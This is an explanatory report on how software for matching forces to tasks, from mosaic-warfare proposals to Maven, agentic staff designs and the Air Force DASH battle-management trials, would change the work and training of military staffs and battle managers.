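# How machine-controlled force tasking affects military staffs and commanders' expertise

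## What staffs and battle managers do, and what a machine would take over

Mosaic warfare is a concept for fighting with many small, specialised units that commanders combine and recombine quickly during an operation. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), part of the US Department of Defense, originated the concept and published an outline of it in 2017. Such a force has far more units than today's, and someone or something has to decide hour by hour where each one goes. The concept gives most of that job to software, an arrangement called machine-controlled force tasking in this report. A human commander sets the tasks, the software matches units to them and proposes how the units should act, and the commander approves the result.

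Staff officers now match forces to tasks before an operation, and battle managers do so during one. This work is part of how officers learn to command. If software takes it over, the armed services may gain speed, but they may also lose one way their commanders learn to judge a plan. The size of either effect depends on what staffs and battle managers do now and how much of it the software would do instead.

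### Commander and staff

A commander has authority over a force and answers for what it does. US joint doctrine divides this job into command and control. *Mission (Command) Complete* (McGiffin, 2024) quotes a definition of command as the "art of motivating and directing people and organizations into action". Control means managing forces and functions by computing what an operation requires, allocating the means, and coordinating the efforts. Under the same definition, control is inherent in command. Mosaic warfare separates the two, an arrangement its advocates describe as "human command and machine control".

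A commander of thousands of people cannot do the control part alone, so a staff of officers gathers information, prepares plans and coordinates units for the commander. The staff works in sections, such as intelligence, operations and supply.

Suppose an army division orders one of its brigades, a few thousand soldiers, to take a river crossing by Thursday. The brigade staff works through seven steps. The U.S. Army's *Staff Organization and Operations*, a manual since superseded, laid them out, and a more recent study guide, Warrior Rising's *About the Military Decision-Making Process (MDMP)*, lists them in the same order. The staff receives the mission, then analyses it to work out what the division really wants and what stands in the way. Third, it develops courses of action, which are candidate plans that say which units do what, and how. One battalion might cross at the bridge while another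 feints upstream, or both might cross upstream at night. The staff war-games each candidate by playing the enemy's likely moves against it, and then compares the candidates. The commander approves one. Finally, the staff writes the order, having already sent the battalions warning orders so that they could start getting ready.

These steps draw on the running estimate, a staff section's continuously updated assessment of its own area. The supply section's estimate might be that the brigade has two days of fuel and that the upstream route would use most of it. Army doctrine, as quoted in Small Wars Journal (2025), says the estimate is for judging whether the current operation is going as the commander intended and whether the next one is supportable. According to a handbook from the Center for Army Lessons Learned, staff members gather the information that matters in their field, work out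 how it affects each course of action, and include the answer in their recommendations. The handbook also warns that a staff unfamiliar with the steps makes early errors that cause increasing trouble as planning continues.

Real staffs often fall short of this. According to the article in Small Wars Journal, they give commanders raw data without analysis. A fair comparison has to measure the machine against existing staffs, including mediocre ones.

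Under the doctrine of mission command, the final order is supposed to tell subordinates what to achieve and leave them to decide how. For example, a brigade tells a battalion to hold the far bank of a river by dawn, and the battalion commander chooses the route. Mission command rests on seven principles, which McGiffin lists. The first is competence, since subordinates' ability limits how far a superior can trust them to act alone.

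### The air tasking order and the battle manager

Air forces do the same kind of work on a fixed schedule. The air component commander, the officer in charge of a joint force's air operations, plans and runs them from a headquarters called an air operations centre. The centre's best-known product is the air tasking order, which assigns missions for a set period, normally 24 hours. Building one usually takes 44 to 96 hours, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Contingency and Crisis Execution* (2016). Because a new order must start every day, about five are in progress at any time: one at the strategy stage, one in detailed planning, one in production, one in the air, and at least one under assessment.

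The U.S. Air Force's *Operational Procedures-Air Operations Center (AOC)/Operations Center (OC)* (2024) sets out who does what. A strategy division turns the joint commander's priorities into a daily directive and recommends how to divide the air effort. The land, sea and other components nominate targets, and a targeting team ranks them in a single draft list. If the directive puts missile sites in the north first, for example, the list opens with the radars that protect them. Somebody must then decide which aircraft will attack each radar, with what weapon and when, and which tankers and jamming aircraft will support them.

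The master air attack plan team is made up of majors and lieutenant colonels who each know a particular aircraft or weapon system. Under the manual, their job is to find "the optimal combination of target, platform, weapon, and timing". The team's chief should have qualified as a mission commander and should know the theatre's plans in depth. The air component commander approves the finished plan, and a production team converts it into the order, which goes out to the units.

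Once the day begins, the plan has to change when, for example, a tanker turns back with a fault or a missile launcher appears where nobody expected one. Battle managers are the officers who direct forces during a fight, pairing aircraft, sensors and weapons with targets as events change. Some sit in the centre's combat operations division, which runs the current day's order. Others work aboard airborne radar aircraft or in control and reporting centres on the ground. For a target like the new launcher, the U.S. Air Force manual describes a small cell in which an attack coordinator, typically a captain or a major, works out which forces could hit it at acceptable risk. A targeting officer picks the weapon and estimates the danger to civilians. The cell's chief weighs the reasonable courses of action and recommends one, and a more senior officer approves it. Aircraft can strike a target within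 minutes of the information coming in, according to U.S. Air Force doctrine, which calls it a misperception that every request must arrive three or four days ahead.

The doctrine attributes the longer timetable to physical constraints: ground crews need time to prepare aircraft, aircrews need time to plan, and the airfields may be far away. Software that matched aircraft to targets in a second would not shorten the time needed to load bombs. It could save only the part of those 44 to 96 hours spent on deliberation and coordination.

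### How machine-controlled force tasking would work

The fullest public description of the alternative is *Mosaic Warfare* (Clark, Patt and Schramm, 2020), a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a policy research institute in Washington. DARPA paid for the study, and Patt had earlier been deputy director of the DARPA office that launched the concept, so it is an advocate's account. It openly calls the potential benefits "largely theoretical" before testing them in wargames.

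The study proposes replacing some large, multi-mission units with clusters of simpler ones, such as a frigate and several uncrewed vessels in place of three destroyers. Its first argument for machine control is that commanders and staffs would struggle to manage so many units by hand. Clark, writing alone in 2021, criticized staffs more bluntly in *The Emergence of Decision-Centric Warfare*, arguing that staff-driven planning is too slow and that staffs that try to speed it up will probably fall back on doctrine and habit, which an enemy can predict. A machine could search every combination of units and tactics, including some no staff would think of.

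The commander first works out an overall approach to the operation, then writes task orders, which are instructions to the control system, the software that matches forces to tasks. In the simplified version that Clark and colleagues used for their wargames, a task order gave the task's nature, context, location, timing and priority, and the risk the commander would tolerate. For example, a commander might order the system to blind the coastal radar before four in the morning, ahead of everything else that night, and accept the loss of uncrewed aircraft. The commander also selects an estimate of the enemy's size and effectiveness.

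The control system identifies the forces that the commander can communicate with, and keeps their number within what one person can manage. The commander then chooses which of these units to make available. The chain of command therefore depends on which communications survive the enemy's jamming, whereas planners today first decide who commands whom and then try to build a network to support it.

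Next the control system queries the available units, which "bid" for the tasks. Each bid contains data on the unit's distance, speed, condition, capabilities and likelihood of success. The wargame software took the tasks in order of priority and assigned units in a kind of auction. The study compares this to a ride-sharing application, which sends the driver who has a suitable car and can arrive soonest. For the coastal radar, a less capable jamming drone twenty minutes away could be chosen over a better one two hours away.

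The control system assembles courses of action from the bids. It uses modelling and simulation to predict their outcomes and presents one or more to the commander. Each course of action specifies the units, tactics and movements for every task. The commander and staff check the proposals against the strategy and higher-level guidance. This check limits how many tasks one commander can run at once.

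If a proposal passes, the commander approves it. If none does, the commander changes the task order and runs the system again. Commanders in the study's wargames had no other option because the rules barred them from assembling their own plans, partly to keep them from reverting to habitual tactics. Each new run takes time, and according to the study, repeated runs could reduce some of the speed advantage the arrangement is meant to provide.

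Human staffs would send out the orders at first, and the control system would do so later. The study proposed introducing the system as a whole gradually too. The system would begin by advising commanders, who would scrutinise its output, and would manage execution only as they came to trust its results. Units in the field would carry out their tasks, predict one another's movements when they lost contact, and report back when they had finished, could not go on, or found something the commander had specified, such as an unexpected enemy force. The process as designed relies only on narrow AI. A system that decided for itself what needed doing, wrote its own task orders and approved its own plan would be general AI in the study's terms.

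Here is the same work beside the people who do it now.

| Work | Army headquarters today | Air operations centre today | Process in the 2020 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting tasks and priorities | Commander, helped by the staff's mission analysis | Air component commander and strategy division | Commander, in task orders |
| Judging the enemy's strength | Intelligence section | Intelligence division | Commander selects an estimate |
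| Knowing the state of friendly units | Staff sections, in running estimates | Planners, duty officers and liaison officers | Units report it in their bids |
| Choosing units and tactics, testing the plan | Staff | Master air attack plan team | Control system |
| Approving the plan | Commander | Air component commander | Commander, with any staff |
| Writing and sending orders | Staff | Production team | Staff at first, later the control system |
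| Adjusting during the fight | Commander and operations section | Combat operations division and battle managers | Commander and control system |

In the study's process, commanders would still set the aim and approve the plan, so their formal role would barely change. But their options would come from a simulation, whereas today they come from officers who have spent hours arguing over them and whom the commander can question.

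An intelligence section now produces the estimate of the enemy and can explain its doubts. In the new process, the estimate becomes a setting that the commander selects, and a wrong setting would affect every plan the software then simulated. Somebody would still have to supply the figure, so the process depends on some intelligence work that it does not perform.

The army, navy and air force also make many of the decisions about which units fight together. Clark points out that they do this long before an operation, because they organise and train units and then send them to the regional commanders ready-made. They have a reason to limit the variety of combinations, since preparing and certifying each new one costs money. Machine-controlled force tasking would therefore take some choices away from the services as well as from headquarters planners.

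### What the study expected of people

Clark and colleagues wrote that the control system would empower "very junior leaders with minimal staff" to manage the forces under their command. They reasoned that if jamming cuts a senior headquarters off from its units, command has to move to small, lower-level cells that can still talk among themselves, and a small cell has no room for a planning staff. These leaders would be considerably less senior than the people who now match aircraft to targets in an air operations centre, who are majors and lieutenant colonels, generally with a decade or more of service.

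The study presents this as a repair to mission command. It argues that, as the services now practise it, a junior commander who loses contact with headquarters also loses the planners, and will then decide badly or act predictably. Software would do the missing planners' work. This sits awkwardly with mission command, which leaves the "how" to the subordinate, because the control system's courses of action include tactics. The study eases the conflict by letting the bidding units propose and refine their own tactics. How much freedom that leaves a human subordinate would depend on how the software worked in practice.

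McGiffin, an Army captain writing about the Pentagon's wider effort to link all the services' sensors and weapons in one network, expects almost the opposite. If the network delivers timely information and machine analysis straight to senior commanders, intermediate headquarters become "extraneous and cumbersome". Control could then shift back up the chain as autonomous platforms replace some subordinate units. The two forecasts differ mainly over whether communications hold. Authority moves down to junior leaders with software when communications fail, and can move up when they work. In both cases, the middle layers, where many staff officers serve, get thinner.

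The top of the command structure would also change. A joint task force today has one commander over separate component commanders for air, land and sea. Clark and colleagues would replace this hierarchy with interdependent commanders, each in charge of a force that mixes all the domains. The size of each force would depend on the tasks and on who can communicate with whom. A career naval officer might then be tasking ground troops and aircraft.

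The study discusses training only briefly. It argues that much of current training stresses uniformity and process so that everyone's efforts fit together once fighting starts. Future training for commanders might centre on creativity in writing task orders, or on adaptability under stress and in unfamiliar situations. Commanders and operators would also need to become comfortable with autonomous systems and better understand how the control system works.

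The authors expected the competence that the concept demands of new recruits to make recruiting harder, and they did not expect the machine to let the services recruit less able people. The services would have to compete with other employers for these recruits while the share of the population eligible to serve was shrinking, and the cost of persuading them to join and stay would probably rise.

The study covers all of this, from the new command structure to the recruits, in about a page. It leaves recruiting, training, developing and retaining people, including the costs, for further research. Its suggestions for training also don't address how an officer who has never built a plan by hand would learn to tell a good one from a bad one.

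## Which staff work machines replace and which remains

In the scheme that Clark and colleagues proposed, software takes over choosing units and testing plans. Staff officers also produce information, coordinate people and answer for their advice. For example, an intelligence officer might work out from scattered reports where the enemy is, then persuade the operations section to lend a reconnaissance drone. The same officer might advise the commander to delay the attack, and take the blame if that advice turns out to be bad.

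In *The Machine Staff*, Richards and Arrington (2026) argue that AI should shrink only the part of a headquarters that produces information. They say the part that coordinates that information and answers for it should stay "largely intact." They wrote after an Air Force trial in which software built courses of action far faster than people did.

Richards and Arrington argue that software can now do much of the reading and thinking that armies divide among staff sections. It can search large bodies of material, reconcile conflicting reports, and revise the result as conditions change. If it does this well, a headquarters needs fewer people. Richards and Arrington expect the largest staff reductions in combining intelligence and updating running estimates, and they want each remaining officer to have more expertise.

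The argument depends on a headquarters being able to lose most of its information workers without harming its other work. The running estimate is a good test of this because keeping one involves all of a staff's work.

### From raw reports to a recommendation

Suppose the brigade that must seize a river crossing by Thursday burns 40,000 litres of fuel a day. On Tuesday evening its battalions report a total of 80,000 litres, or two days' supply. But one battalion sent its figure before a march that used 10,000 litres, so the real total is 70,000. The upstream route would take 60,000, leaving the brigade with 10,000 litres at the far bank, enough for six hours.

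All of this is information work. Software with access to the battalions' reports could do it, and repeat it whenever a new report arrived. The software might be better than a tired captain at noticing that a report was out of date.

Suppose a supply officer wants to send a fuel convoy down a road that the engineers need the same night for their bridging equipment. The officer has to talk to the engineers and the operations section. Software could work out a timetable that fits both on the road, but somebody still has to get the engineers to accept the later slot and find military police, who may already have another job, to direct the traffic.

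The supply officer then tells the commander that the upstream crossing will work if the convoy is across by four in the morning, and advises against it otherwise. The commander asks how far to trust the fuel figures. The officer replies that this battalion usually reports less fuel than it has, so the margin is probably a little larger than it looks. If the brigade later runs out of fuel, the officer will have to account for that reply.

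Under Richards and Arrington's proposal, a supply section of six might shrink to two or three people, who would take the software's estimate, decide about the road and advise the commander. The smaller section would be weakest at answering the commander's question about the figures. The officer could answer it because of long practice in reading this battalion's reports, which the software would read instead.

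### What headquarters use now

Some of the software already exists. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines data and intelligence from many separate systems and speeds up targeting. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Much of the growth came with the war against Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of that war. In March the deputy defense secretary ordered officials to make Maven a program of record by the end of the fiscal year. NATO announced in August that its own Maven had reached full operational capability, according to *Strategy and AI, Part I* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026), and some 550 people used it at the alliance's Joint Warfare Centre.

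Maven also helps match weapons to targets. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the Pentagon's public demonstrations. In them, a user selects a target that the software has detected and compares nearby aircraft and weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user then orders the strike and watches the result. This process resembles the bidding in Clark and colleagues' study, except that a person picks the unit.

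In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a project that uses AI agents. These programs carry out a series of tasks towards a goal without a person directing each step. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, describes the aim as putting such agents into command systems like Maven. The Pacific, Southern and European commands are partners, according to *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, a release from the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself. Richards and Arrington report that the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds, while people select the targets. In *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, Tucker (2026) reports continuing concern about how much power software agents have and who governs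 them.

Other tools are at an earlier stage. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes COA-GPT, experimental software meant to plan courses of action in seconds rather than hours or days. Vincent's *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (2026) reports that during the Iran war, technical experts sat with operators at U.S. Transportation Command, which moves the military's people and cargo, and built prototypes of dozens of apps.

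These figures measure how far the software has spread, not how much staff work it has replaced, since a user may be an analyst who relies on Maven all day or an officer who opens it for a map. Progress is also uneven. Stanley told Harper's conference audience that the Pentagon is very good at tactical uses of AI but not yet good at connecting its supply and logistics data. He was referring to supply chains that run back to the factory, but a brigade's fuel estimate draws on the same sort of data, so it may be harder to automate than a list of targets.

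### Faster drafts and more checking

Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, three captains in the 101st Airborne Division, wrote for the Modern War Institute at West Point about how a brigade staff used such tools in a large exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Twelve hours into planning, the brigade's lead plans officer put on a headset, stood at the map and talked through a defensive operation for about twenty minutes. The intelligence and fire support officers added details. Software transcribed the talk, and thirty minutes later an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of the brigade's order in the Army's required format.

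The staff also used one tool to pull the tasks and deadlines out of the division's order, and the brigade sent its battalions a warning order within an hour. Another tool drafted parts of the mission analysis. When the plan changed, AI helped the staff update all the timelines and task lists. The brigade's executive officer also had AI write awkward questions for the staff, such as what happens to the artillery plan if the main attack breaks through thirty minutes early. The brigade produced three complete orders in about 23 hours each, which met the Army's rule that a headquarters should use only a third of the available time and leave the rest to its subordinates.

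The captains kept AI out of developing courses of action, which the plans officer, the commander and the operations officer did by hand at the map. Clark and colleagues would have software do this work.

The captains report that the drafts contained wrong unit names, phase lines in the wrong order, plausible map features that did not exist, and travel times that were off by thirty to sixty minutes. Any of these errors could have led to a missed meeting between units or to troops firing on their own side. The section chiefs caught them because they did not trust the output until they had checked it.

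Three members of the staff wrote this report about their own success. No second brigade planned the same operations without the tools, so the claim that most brigades are slower rests on the captains' experience. Still, the detail about errors makes the account more believable, and it is directly relevant to Richards and Arrington's proposal. The tools removed a lot of typing, searching and reformatting, but people who knew what the right answer should look like still had to do the checking.

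The captains also report saving hours of work, which their staff spent thinking about the plan. If the Army had instead cut staff posts in proportion to the hours saved, it would have lost that thinking time and perhaps some of the people who caught the errors.

### Twenty people and two thousand

People in this debate often cite a much larger saving. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had required 2,000 in 2003, according to a 2026 report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

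The comparison is at least two years older, since it appears in an earlier CSET paper, *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), which describes how the corps developed Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco wrote that the corps had matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which many regard as the most efficient in US military history. The corps had roughly 20 people in its cell, while the Iraq cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

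That wording leaves open whether 2,000 people worked in the Iraq cell or whether the number includes everyone who supported it. If it includes supporters, a fair count for the corps would also include the people who supported its 20, such as the engineers who kept revising the software. At least 21 companies helped develop it, in 90-day cycles. The later report unambiguously calls the 2,000 a team.

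Probasco gives no footnote for the comparison. The research consisted largely of interviews with unnamed corps members, Pentagon officials and contractors, most of whom had a stake in Maven's success. The paper gives no figures for how many targets either cell handled, how fast, or with how many mistakes. And the corps was exercising against practice targets, while the Iraq cell was fighting a war.

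A large reduction in staff is still plausible. Maven highlights images for analysts to look at, then carries a request from the analyst to the person who chooses targets, on to the firing unit, and back to the analysts who assess the damage. Without it, soldiers did those steps by hand. But this is a targeting cell, where most of the work is handling information, so a planner can infer little about the size of a whole headquarters from a hundredfold reduction there.

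In 2024, Probasco called Maven's long-term prospects unclear and said its creation was perhaps more an organisational feat than a technical one. Probasco's later *Foreign Affairs* essay, *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (2026), is about how growing AI use affects military decision-making and human judgment, according to CSET's notice of it.

### Who gives way

Richards and Arrington are too cautious about coordination, which should shrink along with the information work because part of it is exchanging information. If the supply and engineer sections can see the same live map, neither has to call the other to ask where its trucks are. The 101st Airborne's brigade used AI to keep its documents consistent, which officers otherwise do by hand and by asking around.

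Faster information can also make coordination harder. *Automating the Action Officer* (Canter, 2026) describes the staff at the Pentagon and other security agencies who prepare papers and briefings and get other offices to agree to them. Canter, who has held such jobs, divides the work into five stages: receiving a requirement, deciding who will handle it, analysing the problem, producing a paper or briefing, and following the matter through until it is finished. Canter thinks agencies can automate much of this. But if they do so unevenly, teams that depend on one another will work at very different speeds, and somebody will have to spend time coordinating them again.

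The hardest part of coordination is deciding whose needs come first. In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, Denzel (2026), a Marine Corps planner at U.S. Forces Japan, describes what AI contributed to that work there. The planners used Maven, which included Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet, for real campaign planning on classified networks. Their headquarters has to keep forces ready, manage the alliance, carry out policy and conduct diplomacy, drawing on different authorities for these jobs.

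The planners used the models to define the command's roles. Each framework the models produced organised the tasks well but had a flaw, usually that it put one role beneath another. Generating a new framework took almost no effort, so the planners could compare several and find the flaws in each. They advised the commander to accept three distinct roles, each with its own missions, and to stop looking for a single framework that covered them all.

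So AI helped these planners find the choice they had to make, but Denzel also saw staffs treat a coherent recommendation from the software as a decision. A plan can give every objective equal weight and look complete even though nobody has chosen between them. In the river crossing, a timetable that split the road evenly between the fuel convoy and the bridging equipment might look fair but delay both. This is one officer's account, without a comparison group, but it describes real planning, and Denzel reports both benefits and failures.

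### Designs that hand coordination to software

Jensen and Strohmeyer (2025) go further than Richards and Arrington. In *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a CSIS study, they argue that the present staff system, which dates back to Napoleon, is too slow. They note that a division's main command post can already outpace the supply and protection staffs located elsewhere, which is an example in the field of Canter's problem. They propose three replacements.

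The "networked" staff keeps a small human team in each section and gives each section its own AI agent. The agents exchange information, and people review their output. In the "relational" staff, groups of agents run whole planning cycles among themselves in seconds, and a person, probably the commander, chooses between their competing plans. The "adaptive" staff is a small team working with a planning agent, while other agents keep correcting the plan as readiness, supplies and the enemy change.

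In a networked staff planning the river crossing, an officer in each section would check what the supply and engineer agents had exchanged about the road. In a relational staff, the agents would settle the conflict over the road without any negotiation between officers, and the commander might see two finished plans, one with the convoy first and one with the bridge first.

To compare the designs, Jensen and Strohmeyer gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude access to more than 200 texts on sociology, staff history, and American and Chinese doctrine. They had the models develop the designs, list their strengths and weaknesses, and judge how each staff would cope with a Chinese blockade, a missile campaign and a landing. Experienced officers discussed the answers in three workshops of about ten people. The models also gave each design 90 scores, which are averaged below.

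| Chinese campaign | Networked | Relational | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | 3.37 | 3.60 | 4.07 |
| Missile and other strikes | 4.10 | 3.50 | 4.40 |
| Landing | 3.30 | 4.60 | 4.23 |
| Overall, as published | 3.59 | 3.90 | 4.39 |

The adaptive staff came first overall, with a published average of 4.39. Its three separate scores average 4.23, which would still put it first. The relational staff did better against a landing, and Jensen and Strohmeyer suggest that such a complicated operation may gain more from coordinated human judgment. However, Jensen wrote in Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures* that the adaptive staff beat the alternatives in each case.

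The scores are weak evidence because language models graded designs that language models had helped draw up, and nobody scored an existing staff on the same problems. The study's key findings include the claim that smaller staffs consistently produced more workable options faster than large traditional ones, but none of its measurements show this. Jensen and Strohmeyer call their results "only illustrative" and ask for years of experiments. The Pentagon's AI office supported the study, and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, whose software the study used. Scale AI has also called for major wargames that use AI to compare staffs with and without agents.

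Jensen and Strohmeyer also point out that if agents do the planning, the staff may lose what it would have learned by doing it, which the scores don't measure. Soldiers often say that plans are worthless but planning is priceless. In the river crossing, the engineers who argued about the road on Tuesday would know on Thursday why the convoy mattered.

### Answering for a machine's plan

An officer can answer for a plan without having written every line of it, as commanders do daily with their staffs' work. But the officer has to understand the plan well enough to defend it, or to withdraw it when it is wrong.

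*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a wargame about the Pacific that officers on a course at the US Army War College played on 18 July 2025. One team had Scale AI's Donovan platform, running the language model GPT-4o. The organisers discouraged the team from using it at the outset because of what they had seen in earlier experiments. As soon as the rules allowed, the team asked it for a solution. Its plan looked sound but ignored resource limits.

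The players noticed the flaw thirty minutes into the game. Even then, one of them deferred to the software, saying, "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the team had anchored on the plan, meaning it kept working from the first answer it received. The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

In another exercise that month, a class of Army strategists drew up US policy after an imagined Chinese cyber-attack. Their proposals left out Taiwan, which the facilitator thought was an important omission, and the output of the software they used, GPT-4o, didn't mention it either. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot reason its way to something for which it has no precedent. One exercise is weak evidence for such a general claim. Neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan, and the students missed it too, though they can presumably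 reason in this way. Newer models are also much more capable than GPT-4o. The exercise does show that software can miss the same things its users miss, and in that case it can't replace a colleague who sees things differently.

Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, but the deference they saw may persist after the model that prompted it is replaced. If better software is right more often, officers will have less reason to check it on any given day, and so less practice at checking when it is wrong. The section chiefs at Fort Polk did check, and the captains attribute this to training and discipline.

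Canter warns that too much automation would break the chain of human accountability. Richards and Arrington also make a strong case that people must remain accountable for advice. That requirement limits how far they can shrink the information work. To answer for a finished fuel estimate, rather than just sign it, a supply officer needs time to trace the figures and enough experience to doubt them. Their smaller staff therefore has to be more expert, but today's experts learned much of what they know in the junior staff jobs that the software would take over.

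### Small headquarters and spare people

Small staffs are also harder to find and easier to move. A large command post fills tents and vehicles, and an enemy can locate it by its radio signals. Jensen points to Ukraine, where static Russian headquarters became targets for artillery, missiles and drones. Jensen and Strohmeyer expect China to attack American decision networks early in a war, and they think staffs that can't disperse and re-form might not survive the opening salvo. Richards and Arrington likewise see a chance to build headquarters that disperse easily and give off fewer signals.

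Jensen and Strohmeyer also describe the risks of smaller staffs. Spare people help a headquarters keep working when it loses its network, or loses a section chief in the middle of a crisis. The danger is clearest in the relational staff, where very few people would have the training to choose between the agents' plans. They warn that an enemy might target these people individually, by blackmail or assassination, before the war started.

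Cutting a staff can work against dispersing it. Suppose a headquarters has 60 people in one place, where one missile could destroy it. If the army spreads them over three posts of 20, each with someone from every section, the same missile leaves two working posts and 40 people. If software then lets the army cut the staff to 20, it can put them all in one post, which is harder to find but has no replacement. Or it can run three posts of six or seven, where a single death may remove the only officer who understands fuel. Most of the protection in this example comes from having several posts, and a smaller staff may not have enough people to run them.

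A smaller staff also depends more on its software. The brigade at Fort Polk used unclassified tools over a working connection, with no enemy trying to break it. The three captains advise brigades to assume that the connection will fail and to rehearse planning without AI. Computers close to the front would help, but a senior Pentagon official quoted by Harper said that secure computing power is one of the department's biggest challenges and that the department still has to solve the problem of getting it to troops at the front.

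Richards and Arrington want the Pentagon to test a smaller staff at one headquarters. To settle whether a staff needs spare people, the Pentagon would have to give a small staff and a full one the same problem and, halfway through, cut the network and remove a section chief.

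## How the battle manager's job changes

The Air Force trial that preceded Richards and Arrington's article was the third in a series about battle managers, the officers who direct forces during a fight. Machine-controlled force tasking would take over more of their work than almost anyone else's. The trials gave people and software similar problems and scored both sets of answers.

### Thirteen decisions

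Before the Air Force could automate battle management, it needed a list of the decisions that battle managers make. Colonel Jonathan Zall developed one in 2022, called the Transformational Model for Decision Advantage. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*, the model divides command and control into 52 "subfunctions", each consisting of a specific choice and the information needed to make it. Thirteen of these make up battle management, and the others belong to command, planning and analysis.

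Suppose a missile launcher appears on a coastal road during an air operation. The table shows how seven of the 13 decisions apply to it. The last column gives the date when DASH, the Air Force's main series of trials, tested software for each decision.

| Decision | Question about the launcher | DASH trial |
|---|---|---|
| Parse orders and plans | Does the day's order put launchers ahead of other targets? | None by July 2026 |
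| Improve situational understanding | Is it real, and what is defending it? | None by July 2026 |
| Perceive actionable entity | Should we attack it, jam it or only watch it? | April 2025 |
| Match effectors | Which aircraft, ship or other system could do that best? | July 2025 |
| Generate battle courses of action | Which tankers, jammers and routes does the attack need, and when? | September 2025 |
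| Posture and sustain assets | Who runs short if a tanker leaves its station? | July 2026 |
| Facilitate coordination and collaboration | Has everyone involved agreed to the timing? | None by July 2026 |

Choosing the units and building the plan around them, the two decisions central to Clark and colleagues' proposal, are among those that have been tested in a trial.

Zall told Brown, in *Air Force plans to add ‘science’ to the ‘art’ of war*, that the model adds science to a process long considered an art. It is meant to separate the tasks that suit machines from those that need a person. It therefore sets out how battle management ought to work, which may differ from what battle managers do today. Zall's colleagues could describe command and control at the Air Force's major commands but could not tell whether it was any good, according to FedScoop's *Air Force develops new model for battle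 management to underpin requirements*.

A clear list of subfunctions lets a company build a tool for one decision in a week or two, but the trials don't test any skill missing from the list. For example, a battle manager may hear in a pilot's voice that the pilot is overloaded and quietly give the next job to someone else. If no subfunction covers that, the trials won't show whether the software can do it.

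### The three trials of 2025

DASH stands for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In each sprint, battle managers and software developers work together for two weeks in Las Vegas, in unclassified offices of the 805th Combat Training Squadron, the Air Force's command-and-control laboratory. The developers watch crews at work, build a tool for one decision, and revise it as the crews try it.

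Four companies and a military coding team took part in DASH 1 in April 2025. Their tools had to recommend what a crew could do about an object, such as attack, rescue or resupply it, within limits such as the rules of engagement. American and Canadian battle managers first fought a simulated battle with their usual equipment, then fought similar ones with the new tools. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, reports that the average decision time fell seven-fold. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the people had alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with about the same error rate.

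Henley works in public affairs for the wing that the squadron belongs to, so this is the organisers' own account. The crews had also practised on one such battle before they used the software, which favoured the tools somewhat. Practice alone is unlikely to have made them seven times faster, but Henley mentions no second group that repeated the exercise without software, so the account doesn't show how much of the gain came from practice.

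DASH 2, held in July with six companies and one military team, tested "match effectors", which means choosing the best available weapon system for a target the crew has already identified. The options included aircraft, Army missile defence batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber operations. In *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that the job is slow by hand because somebody has to find each thing an attack needs. A single attack may need a weapon on one aircraft, a second weapon on another, an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link between them.

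According to the Air Force's request for proposals, posted on BidNet Direct, the assessors wanted to know how many chances to make a decision the crew and software noticed or missed, how quickly and accurately they decided, and how confident the operator was in the result. Crews and developers tested the tools in 45-minute simulated battles.

The tools made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people working alone, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. Tools from two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The tools were about as accurate as the humans. About 70% of one tool's recommendations were valid, and the organisers thought that a single fix to its algorithm would have raised this above 90%.

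Other officials gave different numbers. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the series, told DefenseScoop that the machines were 16 times as fast. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on that team, told The War Zone that the software took about eight seconds and the operators 16 minutes, a 120-fold difference (*Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*). He also said the software produced ten plans to the operators' three, far short of 30 times as many. Ohlund may have been timing the person and the software together while Claude timed only the software, but neither explained his figure. The tools were clearly much faster, but it is less certain how much faster the crews became.

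The quality of the ranking matters far more than the number of options. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem, and a battle manager with a launcher to hit will read perhaps the top three. If 70% of the 300 are valid, 90 are not, and a poor ranking could put some of those 90 in the top three. The tools ranked their answers, and some included reasons. Senior Airman Besner Carranza said matching took about ten minutes in the run without AI and much less with it.

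Claude said that some of the plans were not completely viable. One kind of error was choosing an infrared weapon without allowing for cloud, which can hide the target. Mohan also reported inaccurate results and tools that failed to recognise a particular message. The War Zone's headline calls such errors hallucinations, a word usually used for things a model has made up. Failing to allow for cloud is an ordinary planning mistake that a tired officer could also make.

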